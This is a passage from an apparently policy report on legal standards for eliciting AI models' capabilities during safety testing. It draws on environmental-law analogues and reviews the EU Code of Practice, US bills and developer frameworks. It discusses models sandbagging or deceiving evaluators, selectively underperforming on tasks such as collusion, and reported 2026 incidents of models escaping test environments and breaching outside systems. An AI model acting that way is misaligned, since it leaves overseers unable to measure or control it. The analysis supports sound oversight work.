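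Under a best-available-elicitation standard, the same reasoning would make it hard for a testing authority to keep a method it had called obsolete as the legal standard just because evidence about newer methods was incomplete. The authority would need better evidence for its choice. But a court that rejects a standard may leave the agency to choose a new one, which can take years. The judges sent the choice of a replacement for the ponds back to EPA, which issued new leachate limits in 2024, five years after the ruling.

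The court used the *Chevron* doctrine for the leachate question, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. EPA lost on leachate even with that deference, so the result would probably be the same today. But an agency that wanted to read "best available" loosely would now have less protection in court.

Four months after rejecting ponds as outdated technology, the same court let EPA postpone by two years the earliest compliance dates for two of the wastewater streams that did have modern limits, according to Justia's summary of *Clean Water Action v. EPA* (2019). The judges accepted that the agency had the authority to do this and had explained its decision.

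### Best available control technology and the top-down method

The Clean Air Act comes closer to pre-approval testing, because a company needs a permit before it builds. The requirement typically covers new or modified plants that could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons in certain industries. If the plant is in an area that meets national air-quality standards, the permit must include an emissions limit based on best available control technology (BACT). The permitting authority, often a state agency, bases the limit on the greatest reduction achievable at that particular plant after considering energy, environmental and economic impacts.

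In December 1987 a senior EPA official told agencies to make these decisions from the top down. A draft manual from EPA (1990) divides the method into five steps:

1. The applicant lists every available way of controlling the pollutant, including methods in use abroad and on similar kinds of plant.
2. The applicant removes any option that would not work on this plant for physical, chemical or engineering reasons, and documents why.
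3. The applicant ranks the remaining options by how much pollution they control.
4. The applicant and the authority consider the energy, environmental and economic effects of the top option. If these justify rejecting it, they record the reasons and move to the next one down.
5. The most effective option that nobody has ruled out becomes BACT.

Starting with the strongest option makes it the default. An applicant who accepts it does not have to supply detailed costs for the others, but one who wants something weaker has to persuade the authority. If the process started with the weakest option, the authority would have to argue for each improvement.

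The manual illustrates the first step with an imaginary maker of electronic resistors whose paint gives off fumes. A search produces four options: water-based paint, paint with less solvent, electrostatic spraying that wastes less paint, and equipment that captures the fumes and then burns or absorbs them. The last three can be combined in four ways, making eight options in total. Water-based paint stays on the list at this stage, even though no one had used it on anything similar. The list leaves out doing nothing because the state already requires a 75% cut. A list of single methods would have missed the strongest candidate, which combines three of them. Elicitation methods can also be combined, as GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score with both tools and repeated attempts showed.

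EPA defines "available" by how far a technology has developed along a path from concept through patenting, laboratory tests and pilot tests to licensing and commercial sale. A technology counts as available only once it reaches the licensing and commercial sales stage, and applicants do not have to accept long delays for research to be finished. The equipment must also suit the type of plant. An applicant may volunteer a technology still in development and ask for a special waiver, but by 1990 EPA had approved only a few of these. Applied to AI testing, this definition would exclude many elicitation methods when they first became useful.

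The manual also protects the applicant's basic plan, so the "best" technology is the best for the project the company has already chosen. EPA has not normally required a company that wants to build a coal-fired power station to consider a gas turbine, although gas is cleaner, but it has left states free to look more widely.

Congress did not write the top-down method into the Clean Air Act, and EPA never finalized the draft manual. INGAA's *Options for Addressing EPA’s Best Available Control Technology Top-Down Policy* objects that EPA adopted the policy internally without asking for public comment. INGAA represents gas pipeline companies that need permits for their engines, so it had an interest in a weaker policy, but its objection is about procedure rather than the policy's merits. A regulator who set elicitation requirements through informal guidance would invite the same complaint.

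### A record of past decisions

Case-by-case decisions are only consistent if officials know what their colleagues have decided. EPA therefore keeps a database of air-pollution control technology, including the limits in past permits. According to EPA's *RACT/BACT/LAER Clearinghouse (RBLC) Basic Information*, the database is meant to share information among permitting agencies and help them with later decisions. Users of the current version can search by keyword for a type of plant or control technology. The database could be a model for a register of AI elicitation methods.

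The database affects the outcome of the top-down method because a limit in one plant's permit is usually enough to presume that a similar plant can meet it. An applicant can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that every plant with that limit has failed to meet it. Officials cannot rely on the database alone, because state and local agencies have contributed entries voluntarily, and the 1990 manual tells applicants to search permits, journals and equipment suppliers' information as well.

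The "LAER" in the database's name stands for lowest achievable emission rate, a stricter standard for major new or modified plants in areas that do not meet national air quality standards. The insurance glossary entry *lowest achievable emission rate*, from IRMI, defines it as the stricter of two limits. One is the toughest limit that any state has adopted for that type of plant, unless the owner shows that it is not achievable. The other is the toughest limit that any such plant has achieved in practice. The definition does not mention weighing economic costs, which BACT allows.

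A BACT applicant must include any LAER technology on its list of options, where it usually ranks first. A strict permit issued in a smoggy city can therefore become the starting point for a plant in a region with clean air. The applicant for the second plant may still reject the technology on grounds of cost, but must justify doing so.

### The European Union's reference documents

The EU decides most of this centrally, one industry at a time. Its Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 uses the term "best available techniques" and defines all three words:

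- "Techniques" covers the equipment and also how people design, build, maintain, operate and eventually shut down the plant.
- "Available" techniques have reached a scale that lets the industry use them under economically and technically viable conditions, considering costs and advantages. They count even if nobody uses them in the country concerned, provided the operator has reasonable access to them.
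- "Best" means most effective at achieving a high general level of protection for the environment as a whole.

Cost is part of the test for whether a technique is "available", so techniques that the industry cannot viably use are excluded before the rest are compared to find the best. The definition of "techniques" also includes skill. Two plants with the same filter can have different emissions if one maintains it badly, just as two testers with the same scaffold can get different scores.

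The Commission runs the work from Seville through the "Sevilla process". A technical group includes Commission staff and representatives of national governments, the industry and environmental organisations. The group agrees the scope, collects data from working plants, comments on at least one full draft and tries to reach consensus at a final meeting. The result is a reference document for that industry, known as a BREF. National representatives vote on its most important chapter, the "BAT conclusions", and the Commission publishes that chapter as a formal decision. National authorities then use it when they set permit conditions, but they cannot require a particular technique.

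This process is slow. The EU published its reference document for food, drink and milk factories, which runs to more than 600 pages, in August 2006. The first draft of a replacement, at over 1,000 pages, is dated January 2017, and the Commission adopted the final conclusions in November 2019, 13 years after the original document. The directive's suggested target is eight years. Existing plants then had four years to comply with the new conclusions.

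A wide group of participants makes it harder for one side to control the data, and consensus gives the result some authority. But the people who know most about the techniques work for the companies that will have to pay for them. This weakness would be worse in an AI version, since a few developers have most of the expertise in eliciting frontier models.

The EU revised the directive in 2024. Reference documents often give a range of emission levels. Permit authorities could previously set limits at the lenient end, but they must now set the strictest limit that the individual plant can achieve with the best available techniques. The revision also set up an innovation centre to look for promising techniques before they become standard. The Seville bureau, now called EU-BRITE, kept the same basic process, which several countries outside the EU, including South Korea, have copied.

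### The dispute over BAT

*Reforming Environmental Law*, a 1985 article by the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart, is the best-known attack on these rules. They argued that uniform requirements waste billions of dollars by ignoring that some factories can cut a ton of pollution far more cheaply than others, and that a ton does more harm in some places than in others. They also argued that BAT holds back innovation. New plants face the toughest limits, so companies keep old ones running. A company that has met its limit gains nothing by cutting more, and if it invents a better method, the regulator may make everyone use it. Ackerman and Stewart preferred permits that companies could buy and sell, which would reward any reduction and let the cheapest ones happen first.

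Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, defended BAT in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000). She argued that critics compare existing rules with alternatives that work well only in theory. Regulators can find out what equipment achieves, but often not how much harm a given amount of pollution does. Technology-based limits are also easier to enforce, and they treat companies more predictably and even-handedly.

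The history of toxic air pollution supports Wagner's practical point. From 1970, the Clean Air Act required EPA to limit hazardous air pollutants based on their danger to health. By 1990, the agency had issued standards for only seven. Congress then listed 189 substances and told EPA to start with technology-based limits. A rule that regulators can write may still be an expensive way to cut pollution, so this history does not answer Ackerman and Stewart's objection about cost. BAT rules have also had their own delays, as the power stations' ponds show.

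Not all of the criticism applies to AI testing. Local variation in harm matters much less, because a model released online is available almost everywhere. Uniformity is also useful in testing in a way it isn't in pollution control, because a regulator cannot compare two developers' scores if one tested much harder. The criticism about innovation is more serious. A developer that discovered a better elicitation method would make its own next approval harder and might raise the requirement for the whole industry, so it would have a reason not to look for better methods or not to disclose them.

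### Equipment reduces harm, elicitation measures it

A chimney filter removes soot even if no official reads the meter. Elicitation changes only what the tester knows about a model, not how dangerous the model is, so the public benefits only if someone acts on the result by refusing approval or adding safeguards.

BAT is attractive mainly because the regulator doesn't have to decide how much pollution is safe. The analogy is weaker for AI models because, however good the elicitation, someone still has to choose the capability threshold. That choice is a judgement about harm, and a bad threshold would make even excellent testing almost useless.

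Companies also face different incentives, because better pollution equipment helps a factory comply, while better elicitation makes an AI developer more likely to be refused approval.

Enforcement differs too. A water inspector can measure the discharge without examining the equipment that treated it. An AI regulator would have to examine the testing methods, because a low score may only reflect weak elicitation.

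### The nearer analogue: approved test methods

Environmental law also regulates measurement, and those rules are a closer parallel to elicitation standards. Factories usually sample their own discharges and send the results to the authorities. They benefit from a low reading, just as an AI developer benefits from a low score. The Clean Water Act therefore requires EPA to set test procedures for analysing pollutants that permit applicants must use. EPA keeps a list of approved laboratory methods for each pollutant.

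For years, the rules did not clearly require a factory to choose the more sensitive of two approved test methods, even though their sensitivity can differ enormously. The older approved methods for mercury could reliably measure concentrations down to about 200 nanograms per litre. A newer one, which EPA had approved by 2002, could measure down to 0.5. A common water-quality limit for mercury was 12. A factory whose wastewater contained 100 nanograms per litre, about eight times that limit, could use an older method and truthfully report that it had found no mercury.

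EPA dealt with this in August 2014 with a rule that requires "sufficiently sensitive" methods. Let *L* be the limit that matters for the decision and *m* the lowest concentration that a method can reliably measure. An approved method is sensitive enough if

*m* ≤ *L*.

If no approved method meets this condition, the factory must use the approved method with the smallest *m*. In a permit application, the factory may also use a less sensitive method if the wastewater contains enough of the pollutant for that method to measure.

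The rule accepts any approved method that is good enough for the decision, even if a better one exists, and requires the best approved method only when none is good enough. For AI models, a similar rule might require less elicitation for a model far below the capability threshold than for one close to it. A model that had already crossed the threshold under simple prompting would need no further elicitation to show that it had, much as a crude method is good enough for testing very dirty water.

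Nobody can yet give an elicitation method a value of *m*. A chemist can add a known amount of mercury to clean water and see whether a test method detects it. The closest equivalent in AI is to hide a known ability in a model and see whether testers can recover it. Success would be some evidence that the testers' method is sensitive, but a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one nobody has noticed.

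The fallback is also riskier for AI. If the best approved method for a chemical can measure no less than 20 nanograms and the limit is 12, the regulator knows that a discharge with a clean result could still exceed the limit by up to about 8 nanograms. But when the best available elicitation finds nothing, the regulator does not know how much capability the testing may have missed.

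## What do existing AI laws, codes and company policies already require?

Europe already has a rule about how hard a developer must work to bring out a model's capabilities. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" when they assess an advanced model before release (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3.2). American laws and bills mostly don't address elicitation. The leading developers' own policies go further than these but not as far as the Code.

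The rule is based on Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". In practice, these are the most advanced models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale damage. Providers must evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, a phrase the Act does not define. The Code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter that month as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test.

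### The elicitation rule

Appendix 3.2 requires testers to use techniques that minimise the risk of drawing out too little of what the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. Its examples are adapting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning, and prompt engineering. A developer therefore cannot treat fine-tuning as outside the duty. But because the list only gives examples, it could still argue that a particular test did not need fine-tuning.

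The rule also requires testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. They must also at least match the way customers will probably use the model, including the scaffolds and tools. This covers products that the company is planning or considering, as well as products that people already build on similar models, if the company knows about them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model.

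The original CyberSecEval 2 prompt would not have met the first minimum, because it gave the model less information than an attacker would. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness would not have met the second, because it lacked memory settings that OpenAI's customers can use. Neither benchmark was a test under the Code, but a company that used a similar set-up to judge a dangerous capability would have trouble defending the result.

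A regulator can check the two minimums more easily than "state of the art", because it can look at the products on sale and at what attackers are known to do. The minimum based on attackers helps little with loss of control, where there may be no human attacker to match. For that risk, a company has to rely mainly on the "state of the art" requirement and the duty to guard against deception.

The Code's glossary defines elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, so that testers can accurately measure the full range "that can likely be attained". Read literally, this could include abilities that nobody can measure today because only future methods will bring them out. The duty itself is more practical, since it concerns the techniques testers use.

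Samwald and colleagues also say that evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and that at least 20 business days is suitable for most risks and methods. The teams also need engineering support to find software faults and refusals that might lower the score. This standard applies to the full risk assessment before release and to any later one that new information makes necessary, but quick automated checks during development need not meet it.

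### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

The glossary distinguishes "best practice" from "state of the art", which people often treat as the same. A method is best practice if providers of the most advanced models accept it as the best way to assess or reduce the risks at the time. State of the art goes beyond best practice and means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology.

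A handful of companies build most of these models. If following best practice were enough, they could set the standard themselves, and each would benefit from a low one. Suppose they all run cyber tests with 2 million tokens per task, and the AI Security Institute then shows that using 50 million reveals much more. A company that stayed at 2 million would still be following best practice, but its testing would no longer be state of the art.

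Much of the Code requires only "appropriate" measures. Under the glossary, a company can meet this requirement through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, provided the measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose. Appendix 3.2 does not offer this choice for elicitation, so the drafters evidently wanted a higher standard there than for many other duties.

The glossary's definition leaves unclear whether a powerful method that one company keeps secret is part of the state of the art for rivals who cannot use it. The definition also has no test of cost or technical maturity, unlike the EU's definition of "available" pollution controls. The closest thing to a cost limit is a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation, under which the depth of an assessment should be proportionate to the risk.

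The Commission's request to standards bodies used the same phrase to mean accepted good practice, which is closer to what the Code calls best practice. Signatories must use the Code's definition when reading the chapter, but a company that had not signed could argue that Article 55 itself requires only accepted good practice.

In another recital, signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This resembles EPA's rule on sufficiently sensitive tests, but chemists, unlike AI evaluators, know how sensitive their methods are. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that failing to elicit a capability never proves a model lacks it, ruling out a risk "conclusively" is a very demanding requirement. A company might meet it for a model that is plainly weaker than others in wide use, but is unlikely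 to meet it for a new flagship.

The Code has a separate procedure for weaker models. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the risk.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- No known difference between the models would materially increase the risk.

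The company can then do without outside evaluators. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the chapter came out, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Nobody had to test those older models to the standard of Appendix 3.2, so a danger that early testers missed could also go unnoticed in later models. Comparing benchmark scores is also fair only if the testers worked equally hard on both models.

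### Notification without approval

Signing the Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still binds companies that offer models in the EU without signing, but they must show compliance another way. Even for a signatory, following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

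Each signatory judges its own model. It defines levels of dangerous capability, explains what risk it will accept, allows a safety margin and decides whether the model passes. If the risks are unacceptable by its own criteria, it must reduce them before release. It has to justify those criteria, but nobody outside the company has to agree with them. A signatory could therefore test a dangerous model thoroughly and still release it because the threshold it chose was lenient.

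The company gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must describe how the testers elicited the model's capabilities. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late and provide a shorter interim report in the meantime. The interim report need not cover elicitation, so officials may not learn how thoroughly the company tested the model until three weeks after customers start using it.

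Signatories must also be able to justify their choice of state-of-the-art method if the AI Office asks. This is close to what Barnett and Thiergart proposed in *Declare and Justify*, but the Code requires this justification only from companies that sign it, and only on request.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office had few means of challenging a weak test until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the main powers as requesting technical documents, running its own evaluations, demanding corrective steps and imposing fines. The Act caps fines for providers of these models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to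 etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A company that expects officials to examine its tests after release has some reason to test properly beforehand.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. They came after OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems that summer. More than thirty companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

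Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, others covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and post-release monitoring. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, which requires state-of-the-art evaluation. The office has therefore at least begun to examine compliance with that article.

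Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that the requests included questions about how companies used outside experts to test their models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office was still analysing the answers and had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that these covered the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the questions described in these public accounts concerns the strength of a company's elicitation, although the ones about outside testers come close.

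Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market, so specialists think it does not apply to these cases, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported a Commission official's view that the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

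On that reading, the AI Office could hardly order a company to improve its elicitation during testing. It would have to wait until release and then challenge the assessment. Pre-approval testing would need a law that clearly covers the period before a model reaches the market.

The office also has little independent knowledge of what a company's testers could have found. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as computing use and test results. The Commission is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, as etailment reports, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces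 a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

The office could have its own testers repeat a company's test using stronger methods and see whether the score rose. According to Mondaq, the Act allows such an evaluation when a company has supplied insufficient information. At the time of Hardwareluxx's report, the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic but taken no further action. It had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

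### American laws, bills and guidance

The closest American text to Appendix 3.2 is voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a second draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025. It advises developers to measure how far a model could help realistic attackers. Like the first of the EU rule's two minimums, it uses the likely attacker as the standard for testing.

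California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models but does not mention elicitation. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The EU Code uses a higher benchmark than industry consensus, which is roughly what the Code calls best practice. SB 53 also requires a developer only to describe its approach to using these consensus practices.

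SB 53 could still make a promise about elicitation enforceable. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer promises in its framework to do fine-tuning before every release, it breaks the law by skipping it. But the law does not require developers to make that promise, and they can weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

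New York's legislature came closer to regulating elicitation when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required developers to describe how they would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests had to cover whether someone could increase the risk by modifying the model (fine-tuning), running it with more computing power (inference compute) or combining it with other software (scaffolds). The bill set no level of effort for any of these. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, which doesn't list these methods.

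In Congress, Senator Hawley's bill deals most directly with the strength of testing, but only for jailbreaking. The reported terms of Gottheimer and Lawler's bill do not cover test methods. The Trump administration had not published its testing framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell whether it mentioned elicitation.

| Text | Status | Treatment of elicitation | Official consent before release |
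|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.2 | Voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law | At least state of the art, matching attackers and expected use | No |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary draft guidance | Testing based on realistic attackers | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Signed with major amendments | Covers modification, extra computing power and added software, without the word | No |
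| Hawley's bill | Bill | Jailbreaking at least as strong as real attackers' | No |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | Bill | None reported | Review before release, unless the government misses its deadline |

The EU Code has the strongest elicitation requirement but gives officials no power to approve a release. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give officials something close to that power but, as reported, would leave the National Security Agency to decide how thoroughly to test.

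### What the leading developers have promised

OpenAI came close to promising best available elicitation in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Its tests were to approximate everything the attackers in its threat model could extract. Testers would use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refused, and the best scaffolds available at the time. OpenAI also acknowledged that any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because methods keep improving.

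OpenAI's promise was less complete on fine-tuning. It tied its testing methods to the access outsiders would have, and gave fine-tuning as an example of what it would do if it planned to release the weights. This makes sense if the weights stay secret, but someone who steals them can fine-tune a model that OpenAI may have tested only with prompts and scaffolds.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since replaced, Anthropic committed to testing versions of its models without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities, because attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. It would also consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. This commitment to basic fine-tuning was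 more definite than OpenAI's, but Anthropic did not commit to using the best scaffolds available.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It aimed to give models "appropriate" scaffolds and other additions, so that its tests would also reflect the systems people were likely to build with the models. This resembles the EU rule's minimum on expected use. Google DeepMind named no particular method and would itself decide what was appropriate.

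All three developers have signed the EU Code, so their duty under Appendix 3.2 does not depend on the wording of these policies. Following a policy that promises less than the state of the art would not fulfil that duty.

### What developers have done

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, compared seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber attacks. One reviewer complained that even these three usually left out the reasoning that connects a test to the risk it is meant to measure. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot judge whether the elicitation was strong enough for the risk.

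The leading developers run many tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. Both companies were testing capable agents with tools, not just asking models written questions. But even a large number of runs can leave a wide elicitation gap if they all have the same low token limit or unsuitable scaffold.

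Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss-120b remains one of the more thorough published examples, and it roughly matches what Appendix 3.2 requires for a misuse risk. OpenAI had a particular reason to go that far, because it could not recall the weights after publishing them.

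## How could "best" and "available" be defined?

Signatories to the EU Code commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation, but each must work out what that means for a particular test. A regulator that had to approve or refuse a model would need a firmer definition, because a developer whose model failed would argue that the testers had gone too far, and critics of an approval would argue that they had done too little. The rules would have to specify whose methods count and as of what date, how hard testers must work, whether they should match a likely attacker or look for the most the model can do, and how far cost can excuse less thorough testing.

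### Whose methods, and on what date?

The narrowest definition would count only published methods. A regulator could then compare two developers' scores, because both would have had access to the same methods. But a developer could leave its best unpublished software out of the test. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published elicitation guidelines and some basic agents for testers in March 2024, it expected the large developers to have significantly better agents of their own.

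If "available" also covered methods on sale, it would include features that any customer can use, such as the two memory settings that improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. EPA uses roughly the same test for pollution equipment. Commercial sale alone would be a poor test for elicitation methods, because researchers often publish a new method before anyone sells it, so a drafter would need to count both published methods and those on sale.

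A developer's own unpublished methods often give the most accurate picture of its model. For example, testers limited to public methods would probably have found less capability in gpt-oss-120b than OpenAI did with its internal training techniques. But if unpublished methods count, a developer with a strong research team faces a stricter test than a rival without one, and the regulator cannot compare their scores directly. The regulator could ask for two scores, much as ARC Prize publishes results from two harnesses. It would compare models on the score from public methods and decide on approval using the score from the developer's best methods.

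A law can't sensibly require a company to use a rival's secret method. The EU's pollution rules avoid this problem by counting a technique as available only if the operator has reasonable access to it. A similar clause for elicitation might count a method as available to a developer if someone has published it or sells it, or if the developer already has it.

The date used to judge which method is best and available matters because testing takes weeks and methods can change during that time. If the law fixes the standard on the day testing starts, the developer knows what it has to do, but the regulator may have to approve a model after learning of a better method. If the law uses the day of the decision, a method published that morning could force the developer to start again. A compromise would be to fix the standard at the start and require the developer to report any stronger method it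 learns of before the decision. The regulator could then order one more run if the new method seemed likely to change the outcome.

### How much effort is enough?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that dangerous-capability tests should aim to find the score someone could probably reach with about as much fine-tuning, prompting or inference compute as a motivated bad actor would use. It says there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done", because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance on a task. The company thinks that deliberately using more elicitation than the attacker would is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and it leaves the right amount as an open question.

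A developer has an interest in that conclusion, since extra effort tends to raise the score. The point about wasted effort is still fair, because a duty to find a model's maximum has no end point and could absorb any amount of money. But aiming only to match the attacker leaves no margin for misjudging who the attacker is. An approval rule should probably require somewhat more than a match, particularly where the possible harm is very large.

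An attacker-based rule is only as definite as its description of the attacker's skills, knowledge and computing power. Company policies rarely include this much detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, gave one company 75% for linking its elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. Even that policy left out the attackers' assumed resources and how much computing power the company would spend on fine-tuning. A regulator could specify figures, for example by assuming a team of five engineers with three months, a million dollars of computing and a copy of the weights.

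Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, explains in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* how to tell whether testers have met such a standard. It compares the testers' labour and skill with those of potential attackers. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. The red team is weaker than the whole open-source community, but it can read the same published research as the terrorists, so it can keep up with them. No team can anticipate everything the research community will discover later, so an attacker-based test is most informative about the period soon after it.

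### What people can extract and what deployment may unlock

A person might get more out of a model than the testers did. Redwood calls work on this problem human-bounding elicitation, because it puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or building software around it. A model might also do something dangerous in real use that it never did in the test, without anyone trying to make it. Something in its new surroundings, such as signs that nobody is testing it any longer, might trigger the behaviour. Redwood calls work on this problem generalization-bounding elicitation.

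Testers use the same techniques to put an upper limit on what people can extract from a model and on what deployment may unlock, but they have to justify the two limits differently. For the first, they have to show that they are better at elicitation than attackers; for the second, that the model was not holding back. If they rely on prompting a helpful-only model, they need to list the ways a model might underperform, show that the helpful-only training would have removed most of them, and explain why the rest are unlikely. If they fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, they have to show that any underperformance would also appear in the training examples and that training would remove it.

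Redwood gives an example of how the fine-tuning argument can fail. A developer collects ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five. One of the test tasks is colluding with another AI system, and the model does badly at it. The developer cannot conclude that the model is unable to collude. The model may have underperformed on that task alone because collusion is so important, and training on five unrelated tasks may not have corrected this.

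Human examples may also be the wrong training data. Redwood notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to imitate the experts might abandon a way of working that suits it better.

A rule based on attackers would therefore need a separate duty to show that the model had not underperformed. When Redwood wrote its essay, it thought models could barely do the reasoning needed to sandbag selectively, so prompting a helpful-only version was enough. A law should not build in that judgement, because it was about older models.

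### A list of methods or a required result?

The EPA's water rules set a result and let the factory choose how to reach it. A rule for elicitation cannot require testers to reach a score of 50%, for example, because the model may be incapable of that, and nobody knows what score they should have reached.

METR's guidelines suggest some substitutes. Testers could show that their methods recover an ability that somebody has hidden in a model. A second team could try to improve substantially on their score. Evaluators would also declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. They need not rule out that another team could try 100 different strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. They vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce such a gain.

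A list of required methods is easier to check. It might require testers to fine-tune the model to use tools, keep its reasoning between steps and allow 50 million tokens per task. An inspector could confirm this from the test records, but figures like these go out of date. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, ordinary commercial computers soon reached the limit and the government had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit became obsolete too, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

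*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives criteria for deciding how specific a legal requirement should be. Specific rules are more useful when a risk is well understood, when it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, when companies need certainty, or when companies' interests conflict with the public's. These criteria conflict for elicitation because the science is immature, which favours a general principle, but developers benefit from low scores, which favours specific rules.

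Schuett and colleagues recommend keeping requirements for model testing fairly abstract for now, while regulators watch closely how companies apply them and build up their own expertise. The rules would probably become more specific later. They call model evaluation more art than science and warn that detailed requirements might quickly become obsolete. They wrote this in 2024, before the EU Code was finished, and the evidence on token budgets and memory settings has since made some requirements easier to write. A sensible rule today might combine a short list of minimum methods, which a regulator could amend, with a general duty to fix any known weakness the list does not cover, so that developers do not stop at the list.

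In the United States, it also matters who writes the definition. *Legal Considerations* describes a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the phrase covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. The department won in 2011 because the law was ambiguous and the department's reading was reasonable. Courts no longer defer to agencies in this way, a practice known as *Chevron* deference, so a court today would be more likely to choose between the two readings itself. A judge could therefore decide what "best available elicitation" means unless Congress expressly authorised an agency to define and update the phrase.

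### What a required procedure might contain

Such rules could draw on two existing documents, METR's guidelines and the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) checklist. METR designed its procedure mainly for models that work through long tasks on their own, though it says the approach should in principle suit other capabilities. AISI wrote its checklist to make elicitation experiments consistent across its own teams.

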